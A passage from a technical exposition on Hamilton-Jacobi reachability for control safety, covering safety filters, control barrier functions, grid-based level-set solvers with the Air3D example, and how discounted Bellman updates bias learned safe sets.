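Some allowed control always exists, because u* keeps V from falling at all. Borquez and colleagues prove that any κ ≥ 0 preserves safety if V is differentiable, so an operator can change κ while the system is running.

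For a car approaching the wall, the constraint becomes u ≤ a(κV/v − 1). The table gives the highest acceleration, in m/s², that each filter allows at 20 m/s, with α = 0 for the switching filter.

| Distance to wall (m) | V (m) | Switching | κ = 1 | κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 40 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 20 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 35 | 10 | 8 | −4 | 8 |
| 30 | 5 | 8 | −6 | 0 |
| 27.5 | 2.5 | 8 | −7 | −4 |
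| 25 | 0 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

With κ = 0, the filter does not let V decrease, so it applies full braking as soon as the car moves towards the wall, at any distance. This is why, as *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes, engineers who use the optimal safe control usually activate it only near the boundary.

As κ grows, the gradual filter approaches the switching filter. Borquez and colleagues recommend a high κ, which interferes little with the task and needs little tuning. But a high κ brings back the sampling problem, so κ can be high only if the checks are frequent. With κ = 20, a car at 20 m/s with V = 1 may still coast, and 0.1 seconds of coasting lowers V to −1.

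The switching filter needs the gradient of V only near the boundary of the safe set, where it computes u*. The gradual filter needs the gradient throughout the set and solves an optimisation problem at every step. If the dynamics are affine in the control (a term without u plus a term proportional to u), the constraint is linear in u. If the control limits are also linear, the problem is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly.

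### Barrier functions

The gradual constraint comes from control barrier functions (CBFs), which enforce safety by keeping the state inside a chosen set (*Control Barrier Functions*, 2019). A CBF is a differentiable function h that is positive only outside the failure set. Wherever h is positive, some available control must satisfy ∇h · f(x, u) ≥ −κh. More general versions replace κh with another increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which the quadratic program's control varies smoothly enough with the state for the resulting motion to be well defined.

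If V is differentiable, it is a CBF. The practical difference is that reachability computes V from the dynamics and the failure set, while a designer who works with CBFs usually has to propose h and then show that it satisfies the inequality. Three candidates for the car show how this can go:

- h = p fails. The distance falls at speed v whatever the control, and close enough to the wall that is too fast for any κ.
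- h = p − v²/8 for v > 0, and p otherwise, works. It treats the brakes as half as strong as they are, so a car at 20 m/s has to stay 50 metres away instead of 25.
- h = p − v²/32 for v > 0 fails because it assumes brakes twice as strong as the real ones. Near h = 0, no available control satisfies the inequality.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, describe the same trade-off in general. A hand-made CBF often covers only part of the safe set, and limits on the control can leave its quadratic program without a solution. Reachability gives the whole safe set, but the computation grows very quickly with the number of state variables. Their control barrier-value function combines the two:

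B(x, τ) = inf over δ, sup over u(·), min over s in [0, τ] of e^(κs) g(ξ(s)).

The factor e^(κs) gives later margins more weight, the opposite of discounting. Since it is always positive, it does not change the sign of the score, and B has the same safe set as V for every τ. B satisfies

max{ ∂B/∂τ − H(x, ∇B) − κB, B − g } = 0,  with B = g at τ = 0,

so existing reachability solvers can compute it.

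For a car 60 metres away at 20 m/s, V is 35. With κ = 1, B is 60, because under full braking the weighted margin never drops below its starting value. A filter based on B allows any acceleration in this state, while one based on V with the same κ allows at most 6 m/s². But κ is part of the definition of B, so changing κ requires recomputing B.

B also works with a finite horizon. Choi and colleagues simulated a car that had to steer past obstacles to a goal within a set time. With a filter based on B, the car reached the goal safely. A filter based on the long-horizon V kept the car safe but stopped it from reaching the goal, because it required the car to be able to stay safe forever.

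Hirsch and colleagues complete the connection in *Viscosity CBFs*, for systems without a disturbance. They extend CBFs to functions with kinks, using the same kind of test with smooth touching functions that defines a viscosity solution. They then prove that three descriptions of a continuous, non-negative function h are equivalent:

- h satisfies the barrier inequality in this viscosity sense.
- If h itself serves as the margin, the barrier-value function equals h for every horizon.
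- From any state with h > 0, some control signal keeps h above a decaying curve that starts as close to the current value as desired.

The third description is the guarantee a filter designer wants, so the theorem identifies every continuous function that can provide it. Requiring the inequality only where a gradient exists would be too weak, just as the false solution for the trolley satisfied its equation almost everywhere. Allowing kinks also matters in practice because, for example, no differentiable CBF can certify an open square as safe. The pointwise maximum of two viscosity CBFs is also a viscosity CBF, but the minimum may not be, since avoiding one obstacle may mean steering into another.

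### The complaint about abrupt interventions

A switching filter does not intervene until the system is about to leave the safe set, and then it often applies the largest control the actuators allow. When the dynamics are affine in the control and each input has its own limits, the control that maximises ∇V · f lies at those limits, so the filter brakes or turns as hard as possible. If the task controller then steers back toward the boundary, the control can jump back and forth. Choi and colleagues call the resulting motion jerky and add that errors in the computed gradient easily disturb it.

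Borquez and colleagues compared several remedies on a simulated blimp flying among spherical obstacles. One filter still intervenes only at the boundary, but it then applies the control closest to u_task that keeps V from falling. It reduced control effort and jerk compared with the ordinary switching filter, although the blimp slightly entered the obstacles under both filters because of the grid and the time step. The gradual filter kept the blimp clear of the obstacles with κ = 4 and with κ = 0.75, but it required more computation, and with κ = 0.75 the blimp took a long, winding route. In a test on a wheeled robot, lowering κ from 2 to 0.5 kept the robot further from obstacles but increased its jerk, so intervening earlier does not always make the motion smoother.

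Abrupt overrides are a particular problem when a person is driving. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested a gradual filter with 83 people in a realistic car racing simulator. The filter uses a learned function Q(x, u), the smallest margin that results from applying the driver's control u now and the safest controls afterwards, so it can judge a steering or braking input without a model of the car. Drivers reported more control, comfort and satisfaction with the gradual filter than with one that switches at the last moment, and the gradual filter was at least as robust. Compared with no filter, it improved safety and satisfaction without reducing the drivers' sense of control. Because Q is a trained network, the evidence for safety comes from these trials and not from a proof like the one above.

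Both kinds of filter, smoothed or not, correct only the current control, and Borquez and colleagues warn that this can be short-sighted. A planner that predicts when the filter will intervene can choose a route that avoids the intervention. Oh and colleagues trace this approach through earlier work on robots that operate among people.

Predictive filters simulate the proposed plan and change it if the simulation predicts a violation, so they do not need a safe set computed in advance. In *Shield-Loco*, Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026) built one for a four-legged robot. It uses a full physics simulation to search for safer footholds. In cluttered simulated scenes, the robot had fewer collisions and followed the intended footsteps more closely than it did with a reachability filter or a CBF filter. However, both of those filters modeled the robot as a unicycle, so the results reflect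 that simplified model as much as the filters themselves.

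## Solving the equation on a grid

A short formula gives V for the car, but most systems have no such formula, so a computer has to approximate V at a finite number of states. The usual approach, the level-set method, stores V at the points of a grid and locates the edge of the safe set as the level set V = 0, which can run between grid points. The software by Mitchell and colleagues works this way, and recent solvers for graphics processors (GPUs) use the same techniques. *LevelSetPy* (Molu, 2025) and *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describe examples of these GPU solvers.

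### The algorithm

For a state with a single entry x and grid points Δx apart, the steps are:

1. Set V = g at every grid point, which is the exact answer for τ = 0.
2. At each point i, compute the slope on either side, q⁻ = (Vᵢ − Vᵢ₋₁)/Δx and q⁺ = (Vᵢ₊₁ − Vᵢ)/Δx.
3. Compute a stabilised Hamiltonian, Ĥ = H(x, (q⁻ + q⁺)/2) + σ(q⁺ − q⁻)/2, where σ is at least the highest speed at which the state can move along the axis.
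4. Replace V by V + Δτ Ĥ for a small time step Δτ.
5. Wherever V now exceeds g, set it back to g.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until τ reaches the horizon or V stops changing.

With more state variables, each axis has its own pair of slopes and σ term. Step 3 is the Lax-Friedrichs scheme, and step 5 enforces the variational inequality's constraint V ≤ g. Weekly and Bayen instead cap V at its value from the previous time step, which matches the other form of the equation, ∂V/∂τ = min{0, H}.

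### Why the extra term is needed

Suppose the earlier robot, between walls at x = −1 and x = 1 with g = 1 − |x|, has no motor and wind can push it either way at up to 1 m/s. Then H = −|∂V/∂x|, and the true value is V = 1 − |x| − τ. On a grid with 0.5-metre spacing, the slopes at x = 0 are +1 on the left and −1 on the right. Their average is zero, so H is zero, and without the σ term V would stay at 1 there forever. The solver would mark the middle as safe, although the wind can blow the robot into a wall within a second. With σ = 1, the extra term is −1, and V falls at the correct rate. The false solution for the trolley also had a kink where the equation failed unnoticed.

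The extra term also picks the correct side. If the state always drifts left at 1 m/s, then H = −∂V/∂x, and with σ = 1 the formula reduces to Ĥ = −q⁻. The right-hand slope drops out, as it should, because the value of a state depends on the states it is moving towards. One time step then gives

new Vᵢ = (1 − λ)Vᵢ + λVᵢ₋₁,  with λ = Δτ/Δx.

For λ ≤ 1, the update is a weighted average of old values, so errors cannot grow. For λ > 1, the first weight is negative and small errors can grow at every step. The state would then cross more than one cell per step, so the neighbouring point would no longer hold the information needed. A finer grid therefore needs shorter time steps as well as more points. Weekly and Bayen keep σΔτ/Δx at or below 0.75.

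### Which way the error points

The σ term equals σΔx/2 times an estimate of the second derivative of V, so it smooths V as diffusion smooths heat, lowering peaks and filling valleys. The term shrinks as the grid gets finer.

Lowering a peak in the value function is cautious because it understates how safe the state is. For the robot between the walls, with a motor and no wind, the true value at x = 0 stays at 1, but the value computed on the 0.5-metre grid with σ = 1 falls to 0.5.

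Filling a valley in V is dangerous because it can make an unsafe state look safe. For example, suppose an obstacle 0.2 metres wide is centred at x = 0, so that g = |x| − 0.1, and the state drifts left at 1 m/s. Starting from x = 0.5, it hits the obstacle after 0.4 seconds. On the same grid, with steps of 0.25 seconds, the computed V at x = 0.5 falls from 0.4 to 0.15 and then to 0.025. This value is still positive, so the solver classifies x = 0.5 as safe for a horizon of half a second, which makes it a false-safe state.

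Practical solvers reduce these errors with better slope estimates. The common choice is fifth-order WENO (weighted essentially non-oscillatory), which uses several neighbouring points and gives little weight to those on the far side of a kink. A Runge-Kutta method, which combines several trial steps, reduces the error from stepping in time. The remaining error can still have either sign, as Mitchell and colleagues warn of their own schemes, which they designed for accuracy.

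Weekly and Bayen show how much such details can matter. On a pursuit problem with four state variables, their tube was 7.1% to 7.5% smaller than that of an established solver, hj_reachability. Someone using only one of the programs would have had little reason to suspect this difference. One cause was the diffusion. Using a single upper bound for σ everywhere, instead of a value fitted to the local slope, enlarged their tube by a little over 2%. The other cause was the rule for assigning values beyond the edge of the grid. When both programs used the same settings, they agreed to within 0.6%.

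### Air3D

The standard test problem, now known as Air3D, has two vehicles moving in a plane at the same constant speed v. The evader tries to avoid a collision and the pursuer tries to cause one. Only their relative position matters, so three numbers are enough: the pursuer's position (x₁, x₂) as seen from the evader, with x₁ pointing straight ahead, and its relative heading ψ. The control u is the evader's turn rate and the disturbance d is the pursuer's:

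ẋ₁ = −v + v cos ψ + u x₂,  ẋ₂ = v sin ψ − u x₁,  ψ̇ = d − u.

The terms u x₂ and u x₁ appear because the coordinates turn with the evader. In the usual version v = 5 m/s, both turn rates lie between −1 and 1 radian per second, and a collision means coming within 5 metres, so g = √(x₁² + x₂²) − 5. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the slopes of V along the three axes, the Hamiltonian is

H = v(cos ψ − 1)q₁ + v sin ψ q₂ + |x₂q₁ − x₁q₂ − q₃| − |q₃|.

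The first absolute value comes from the evader's best turn and the second from the pursuer's, so the solver doesn't have to search over controls at each point.

Air3D is useful because differential game theory gives points on the exact boundary of the tube. Mitchell and colleagues compared their solution with about 240,000 of these points. The largest error was about one grid cell, and the average was below 3% of a cell. They also applied the model, with realistic speeds and turn rates, to about 1,600 cases from the air traffic control centre in Oakland, California. It detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

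### The cost of each extra variable

With 81 points per axis, Air3D needs about 531,000 cells. Each additional state variable multiplies the number of cells by 81. The memory figures in the table are for one copy of V at 4 bytes per cell, although a solver usually needs several copies.

| State variables | Cells | Memory for one copy of V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,561 | 26 kB |
| 3 | 531,441 | 2.1 MB |
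| 4 | 43 million | 172 MB |
| 5 | 3.5 billion | 14 GB |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 TB |

Halving the grid spacing in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells and twice as many time steps, or about 16 times the computation. In six dimensions, it takes about 128 times the computation.

In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues called solving the equation in four or five dimensions "slow but feasible". Mitchell (2007) still described four or more dimensions as a challenge in *A Toolbox of Level Set Methods (Version 1.1)*. Weekly and Bayen's solver now computes the three-dimensional Air3D problem in 9 milliseconds on one workstation GPU, with 51 grid points per axis. A four-dimensional pursuit problem takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per axis and 222 milliseconds with 51. A robot could recompute its safe set while it moves, if a coarse grid is good enough.

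Weekly and Bayen still treat four dimensions as the limit and recommend other methods above it, since faster hardware doesn't change the grid's exponential growth with dimension. A fifth dimension looks possible if the computation is done in advance on a machine with enough memory, but a sixth at this resolution does not look practical.

### Splitting the system

Some systems split into parts that a solver can handle separately. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, require each part to be self-contained, meaning that its rate of change depends only on its own variables. The parts may share variables and controls. A car at constant speed with position (x₁, x₂) and heading θ has

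ẋ₁ = v cos θ,  ẋ₂ = v sin θ,  θ̇ = u.

The two parts are (x₁, θ) and (x₂, θ). Suppose the failure set is a square obstacle, where |x₁| ≤ 0.5 and |x₂| ≤ 0.5. The car misses the square if it misses in either coordinate, so a state is unsafe at a given final moment exactly when both parts are unsafe. Intersecting the unsafe sets of the two parts therefore gives the exact answer. With 251 points per axis, the direct computation took about 80 minutes and the split one about 30 seconds, and their results were indistinguishable.

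The accuracy of combining separately computed results depends on the shape of the failure set. If failure means hitting either of two walls, the car has to miss both with the same steering input. It might be able to avoid each wall alone but not both, so the combined result can label unsafe states as safe. For this kind of failure set, the method is exact only if the parts share no control. A disturbance that affects both parts makes the result cautious, because the method assumes the worst disturbance for each part separately.

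Tubes are harder than sets for a single final moment because a tube does not include the time at which failure happens. The car may line up with the square in x₁ at one moment and in x₂ at another without ever touching it, so intersecting the two tubes is too cautious. Chen and colleagues instead intersect the sets for each moment and take the union over time. They state that this is exact if none of these sets is empty.

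That condition is not sufficient in general. Suppose a point must move left at a speed between 1 and 2 m/s, chosen by the controller, and a wall 0.1 metres thick lies 1 metre ahead. The point will hit the wall within 2 seconds whatever the controller does. But the controller can vary the time of impact, so there is no single moment when the point is inside the wall under every control, and the union misses this state. Adding a much thicker obstacle far beyond the wall would keep the sets non-empty, but the union would still miss this state.

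Air3D does not split this way because ẋ₁ depends on x₂ and ẋ₂ on x₁. For such systems, Bansal and colleagues describe an approximate split that treats a missing variable as a disturbance. This can keep the result conservative, but it makes the computed safe set smaller.

### Starting from an earlier solution

If the brakes or the wind change slightly, the old value function is probably close to the new one. A warm start uses it in place of g in step 1. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for unlimited time, any starting function k gives a value that is either exact or too low. With k as the start, a trajectory's score becomes the smaller of its smallest margin and the value of k at its end. Once step 5 has capped k at g, the value of k at the end can lower the score but never raise it.

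If the starting function k is nowhere below the true value function, V converges to the exact solution. This applies to a car whose brakes have weakened if k is its old value function, which is now too optimistic. V then decreases to the correct value, but until it converges it may still be too high for a filter that must keep the car safe indefinitely.

If the brakes have improved, k is too low and V has to rise. For the car, V rises to the correct value provided the solver caps it at g rather than at the previous V, which would block any increase. In general, V can stop changing before it reaches the correct value. An extreme case is the constant V = −10, which satisfied the long-horizon equation everywhere and never changes.

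In the 2019 tests, warm starts were 1.6 times faster than starting from g. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) combines warm starts with decomposition and reports a larger gain. A quadcopter model with ten state variables would need a grid of about 10¹⁷ cells at 50 points per axis. Near hover, the model splits into two parts with four variables and one with two. After a change in the estimated wind, recomputing all three parts from g took 3.1 hours on a 2015 laptop. A warm start reduced this to 22 minutes, and solving first on a coarse grid and then refining reduced it to 2 minutes. The split assumes small tilt angles and no coupling through yaw, so it does not cover aggressive flight.

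### Computing V without a grid

A safety filter needs V and its gradient only at the current state, so storing V everywhere may be unnecessary. For linear dynamics, a Hopf formula gives V at one state by optimising over a single vector q with as many entries as the state. In the simplest case, where H depends only on the gradient, g is convex and only the final moment counts,

V(x, τ) = max over q of [ q · x − g*(q) + τH(q) ],  with g*(q) = max over y of [ q · y − g(y) ].

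The best q is also the gradient of V, wherever that gradient exists. A change of variables brings other linear systems into a similar form, with a time-varying H. Nonlinear systems such as Air3D don't fit directly, because their Hamiltonian depends on the state. Weekly and Bayen describe recent extensions that approximate the dynamics by a linear system and treat the approximation error as an adversarial disturbance, which keeps the guarantee but makes it more conservative.

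*HJ-Gauss* (May 2026) uses random samples instead. It adds a small diffusion of strength ε to the equation and replaces the Hamiltonian by a multiple of the squared gradient, with a coefficient c that it holds fixed for one round. The substitution w = exp(−cV) then turns the problem into the heat equation, whose solution is an average over a bell curve:

V(x, τ) ≈ −(1/c) log( average of exp(−c g(y)) ),

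where the samples y are normally distributed around x with variance ετ in each coordinate. The method computes the gradient from the same samples, updates c and repeats. With N samples and n state variables, memory grows as N·n instead of exponentially in n.

This replacement is exact only when the Hamiltonian is quadratic in the gradient. Reachability Hamiltonians are not, since doubling the gradient doubles H instead of quadrupling it. More samples reduce the sampling error and a smaller ε reduces the error from diffusion, but neither removes the error from replacing H. The paper proposes calling a state safe only if V exceeds a bound on the total error, which leaves a band of undecided states around the boundary.

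In *HJ-Gauss*'s tests with three state variables, the method's average relative error against a grid solution was 2% to 13%. Its largest errors were 0.7 to 1.4, in problems where capture meant coming within 1.5 units. These errors were concentrated near the boundary, where a filter most needs accuracy. The method took 129 seconds to compute 15,625 states, while the grid solver took 1.3 seconds for 91,125 points. *HJ-Gauss* recommends grids for problems with up to four dimensions.

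Its largest joint problem has 15 vehicles and 45 state variables, which it solved in about 13 seconds using 7.2 MB of memory per round. This shows that the method runs at this scale, but not that its safe set is correct. The estimates barely changed between the last rounds, but the iteration can settle on a wrong answer, and no reference solution exists at that size to check them against. The test states were also drawn at random from the whole space, so few were likely to lie near the set's boundary.

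## Bellman updates for safety and the effect of discounting

A grid solver needs a formula for the dynamics and a stored value for every cell. Reinforcement learning instead uses individual steps, each consisting of a state x, the control u applied there and the next state x′. To learn V from such data, we need an equation that relates the value of a state to the value of the next one.

### One step at a time

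In discrete time, the dynamic programming principle compares the margin g(x) now with the smallest margin from x′ onwards. The controller can't change g(x), so it should pick the control that leads to the next state with the highest value:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(x′) }.

This resembles the Bellman equation for rewards, with a minimum in place of the sum and no discount factor. If there is a disturbance, the next state also depends on d, and the equation takes the worst case:

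V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }.

Because the minimum over d is inside the maximum over u, the disturbance can react to the current control, as it can in continuous time. A solver starts with V = g and repeatedly replaces V at every state with the value of the right-hand side. After k rounds, V is the exact value for a horizon of k steps.

The update checks the margin only once per time step. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a car at 20 m/s moves 2 metres per step, so in the model it could pass through a one-metre obstacle without registering a collision. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) avoid this by simulating each step in smaller pieces and using the smallest margin found, as described in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*.

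### How the plain update gets stuck

An update is a contraction if there is a fixed κ below 1 such that, whenever two functions V and W differ by at most ε at every state, their updated versions differ by at most κε. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, a function that the update leaves unchanged, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting function.

The plain safety update is not a contraction. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* points out that any constant function below the lowest margin is a fixed point, like the constant that solved the long-horizon equation earlier. The update leaves any two such constants unchanged, so it does not bring them closer together.

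The same thing happens in ordinary situations, such as when a robot is parked 20 metres from a wall. Its next state is the same as its current one, so its equation is V = min{20, V}, which holds for every number up to 20. If V starts at 5, the updates leave it at 5.

A warm start can end up below the true long-horizon value but never above it, so the true value is the largest fixed point.

A grid solver that starts from g avoids this problem, but a learning program usually starts from arbitrary values, and its estimates fluctuate during training. If the estimate for the parked robot drops too low, the plain update can't raise it.

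### Discounting as a chance of stopping

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced the discounted update that most later work uses:

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of V(x′) }.

To prove that the update is a contraction, we first apply it to two functions V and W that differ by at most ε at every state.

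1. The term (1 − γ)g(x) is the same for both, so it cancels.
2. The best next values differ by at most ε. If some control leads to a V of 7, it leads to a W of at least 7 − ε, and the same holds with V and W exchanged. A minimum over d does not change this argument.
3. Taking the minimum with the same number g(x) cannot increase the difference.
4. Multiplying by γ leaves a difference of at most γε.

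The update therefore has a single fixed point, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most γ. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation* tested a related discounted update on a 161 × 161 grid from two different starting functions, one of them zero everywhere, and the results differed by only 0.0003. Because the updates converge to the same fixed point from any starting function, a warm start from an old value function that is too low no longer risks staying too low.

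Convergence slows as γ approaches 1. Reducing the error to 1% of its initial size can take 44 rounds at γ = 0.9, 459 at γ = 0.99 and about 4,600 at γ = 0.999. Deciding when to stop also becomes harder, because if one more round changes V by at most c, the remaining error can be as large as c/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the error can be 1 even when a round changes V by only 0.01.

*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) describes the discount factor γ as the probability that the episode continues after a step. With probability 1 − γ the episode ends, and only the current margin counts.

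V is exactly the value of a game against an opponent who wants a low score. At each state, the game ends with probability 1 − γ. If it does not, the opponent can end it or let it continue. The score is the margin at the moment the game ends. When γ = 1, the opponent can wait for the worst moment of the trajectory, but when γ is below 1, the game may end by chance before that moment. This value is not the same as the average smallest margin up to a random end. For example, on a forced path with margins 1, 3 and then −1 forever, the average smallest margin at γ = 0.8 is −0.28, while the discounted update gives +0.04.

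### A doomed state with a positive value

Suppose the system has no choice but to pass through margins 3, 2 and 1 and then enter a failure state, where the margin stays at −1. The exact value is −1 at every state on this path. With γ = 0.8, working backwards from the failure state gives:

- Margin 1: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6
- Margin 2: 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.08
- Margin 3: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−0.08) = +0.536

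The first state looks safe, although it leads to failure in three steps. With γ = 0.9, the same calculation gives −0.8, −0.52 and −0.168, so all the signs are correct. For any γ, the first state's value is 3 − γ − γ² − 2γ³, which is negative only when γ is above about 0.878.

The discounted update replaces part of the minimum with g(x), which is at least as large as the minimum, so its fixed point is never below the true value. A state with a negative discounted value is therefore unsafe, but a state with a positive one may also be unsafe.

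For the braking car, the bias is easy to compute because full braking keeps the car as far from the wall as possible at every step. With steps of 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.99, a car travelling at 20 m/s gets a value 2.1 metres too high, which moves the boundary from 25 metres to 22.9. A car 23 metres from the wall then has a positive value, even though it hits the wall at 5.7 m/s under full braking. With γ = 0.999, the bias is 0.2 metres.

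The bias depends on both γ and the length of the time step. With steps of 0.01 seconds and the same γ = 0.99, the chance of stopping within any given second is much higher, and the bias grows to about 12 metres. A shorter time step therefore requires a γ closer to 1 to keep the bias from growing.

In the terms used earlier, this is an approximation error, since the model of the car is correct. But longer training or a larger network doesn't reduce it, because the update converges to the wrong function. The usual remedy is to raise γ towards 1 during training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *λ-Reachability* that this is a compromise, because the contraction requires γ < 1, while accuracy requires γ to approach 1. In their discounted baseline, they raised γ from 0.9 to 0.99.

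### Other ways to discount

The most obvious way to discount would be to multiply the margin t steps ahead by γᵗ and take the minimum. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation* rejects this idea. Discounting should make later margins matter less, but shrinking a positive margin makes it more likely to be the minimum. The paper therefore first subtracts an upper bound L on the margin, so that every term is zero or negative, and adds L back at the end. The resulting update is

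Z(x) = min{ g(x), (1 − γ)L + γ max over u of Z(x′) }.

This update is also a contraction with factor γ and also too optimistic. On the path above, with L = 3, the first state gets a value of +0.952 at γ = 0.8 and +0.084 at γ = 0.9. For the same γ, Z is never below Fisac and colleagues' value, because its update mixes in the best possible margin, while theirs mixes in the current margin.

The paper also gives a threshold that corrects the bias. If the worst moment always comes within n steps, every state with Z > L(1 − γⁿ) is safe. On the path, with γ = 0.8 and n = 3, the threshold is 1.464, which correctly excludes the first state. But it also excludes a robot parked permanently at a safe margin of 1. If the worst moment can be arbitrarily far away, the threshold rises to L and no state passes. The paper tested both thresholds, with a limit of 2 seconds, on a two-variable system that had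 to stay inside a box. The sets given by the original and corrected thresholds bracketed the exact safe set, more tightly at a lower discount rate.

El-Hajj and colleagues return to the obvious method, for a good reason. Multiplying a margin by a positive number never changes its sign. Their update, converted from reaching a target to avoiding failure, is

W(x) = min{ g(x), γ max over u of W(x′) },  with γ = e^(−λσ),

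where σ is the length of a step and λ is the discount rate. On the path, the discounted margins at γ = 0.8 are 3, 1.6, 0.64 and −0.512, and later ones are closer to zero. The first state gets −0.512, and at γ = 0.9 it gets −0.729. It is negative for every γ above zero.

The matching equation in continuous time is max{ ∂W/∂τ − H + λW, W − g } = 0. El-Hajj and colleagues write a minimum instead of the outer maximum, which must be a mistake because W can never exceed g. They build on the barrier-value function of Choi and colleagues, which uses growing weights, e^(κs). Growing weights preserve the sign but don't make the update a contraction, while shrinking weights do both.

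Over an unlimited horizon with a bounded margin, γᵗg approaches zero along every trajectory that never fails, so every safe state has W = 0. A car parked 20 metres from the wall has the same value as one that can stop with a centimetre to spare. A filter that switches when W falls below a small positive threshold would therefore override the controller everywhere. The gradient of W is also zero inside the safe set, so it can't guide a filter that intervenes gradually. Failures far in the future are also hard to detect. With γ = 0.9 and a failure of depth 1 that is 50 steps away, W is about −0.005, which a small training error could hide.

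A finite horizon preserves some of the margin. With a horizon of 25 steps and γ = 0.9, the car parked at 20 metres has a value of 1.44. But the value then depends on the time remaining, so the learning program has to take that time as another input.

Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, drop the minimum altogether. They use a travel cost h that is zero outside the failure set and negative inside it, and add up its discounted values:

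V(x) = max over u of [ h(x, u) + γ V(x′) ].

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with a penalty as the only reward, so standard reinforcement learning software can solve it. Because there is no task reward to outweigh, as there was earlier, a failure penalty of any size works in theory. The value is negative if failure is unavoidable and zero if the controller can avoid it. With a penalty of 1 per step, the first state on the path has a value of −2.56 at γ = 0.8 and −7.29 at γ = 0.9.

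Solanki and colleagues criticise the two older updates because discounting changes the set they describe, as the path shows. But the travel cost provides no margin inside the safe set, whatever the horizon, because it does not measure how close a safe trajectory came to failure. The table compares the first state of the path with a robot parked permanently at a margin of 2.

| Update | Doomed state, γ = 0.8 | Doomed state, γ = 0.9 | Parked at margin 2 |
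|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Fisac and colleagues | +0.536 | −0.168 | 2 |
| Minimum discounted reward, L = 3 | +0.952 | +0.084 | 2 |
| Sign-preserving, unlimited time | −0.512 | −0.729 | 0 |
| Travel cost | −2.56 | −7.29 | 0 |

Which update is better depends on its use. A safety filter needs to know how much safety margin is left, which favours the older updates with γ very close to 1. For finding the safe set, the last two updates give values with the right sign at any γ, but they assign every safe state a value of exactly zero, so a network that outputs 0.001 too little would mark a safe state as unsafe. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning*, handle this by bounding the error and leaving states undecided when their values are too close to zero.

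The methods differ partly because of the margin. Ganai and colleagues note that the two older updates become identical if the margin only records whether the system has failed. If g is −1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere, and L = 0, both give −γⁿ for a state that fails after n steps. The sign is then exact, but the value no longer contains the margin information, as with the newer updates.

There is also a small gap at the boundary. Both newer papers prove their results for a controller that tries to reach a target, and state that avoidance is analogous. From the earlier point on the edge of the disc, the system cannot stay inside but can stay arbitrarily close. In continuous time, both methods give this point the value zero, the same as a safe state. The problem disappears in discrete time with a finite list of controls, because some sequence of controls then attains the best value.

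### Looking more than one step ahead

Chen and colleagues keep the margin and reduce the bias by using several observed steps at once. Their method draws a random number of steps n, continuing after each step with probability β (the λ of their title), and takes the smallest margin over those n steps. With probability ρⁿ, the minimum also includes the current estimate of V at the state where the method stopped. The value is the average of this minimum over the random choices.

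With β = 0, the method always looks one step ahead and reduces exactly to Fisac and colleagues' update with γ = ρ. On the path, ρ = 0.8 and β = 0 give the first state +0.536 again. Raising β to 0.9 lowers this to −0.731, because most draws now extend far enough ahead to include the failure. The contraction also becomes stronger, as its factor, ρ(1 − β)/(1 − βρ), falls from 0.8 to 0.29. In the discounted update, raising γ improves accuracy but weakens the contraction, whereas raising β here improves accuracy and strengthens the contraction.

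This approach requires longer stretches of data and introduces more random variation when the system or the policy is noisy. The observed margins also depend on the policy that produced them. Chen and colleagues therefore compute the value of a given policy without maximizing over controls, so the resulting safe set can be smaller than the one the best controls would achieve.

### Reaching a target while avoiding failure

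For a reach-avoid task, let r be positive inside the target, as before. The controller succeeds if it is in the target now, or if it can succeed from the next state, provided that it is not in the failure set:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max{ r(x), max over u of V(x′) } }.

This is not a contraction either. Hsu and colleagues discount it in the same way as the safety update. If the episode ends now, the score is min{ r(x), g(x) }, so

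V(x) = (1 − γ) min{ r(x), g(x) } + γ min{ g(x), max{ r(x), max over u of V(x′) } }.

The bias now has the opposite sign. Stopping early helps the controller in a safety problem, because failure may not have happened yet, but hurts it in a reach-avoid problem, because it may not have reached the target yet. On a forced path with g = 1 throughout and r equal to −3, −2, −1 and then 1, the true value is 1 everywhere, but the discounted value of the first state is −0.536 at γ = 0.8 and +0.168 at γ = 0.9. These are the values from the path that ended in failure, with their signs reversed.

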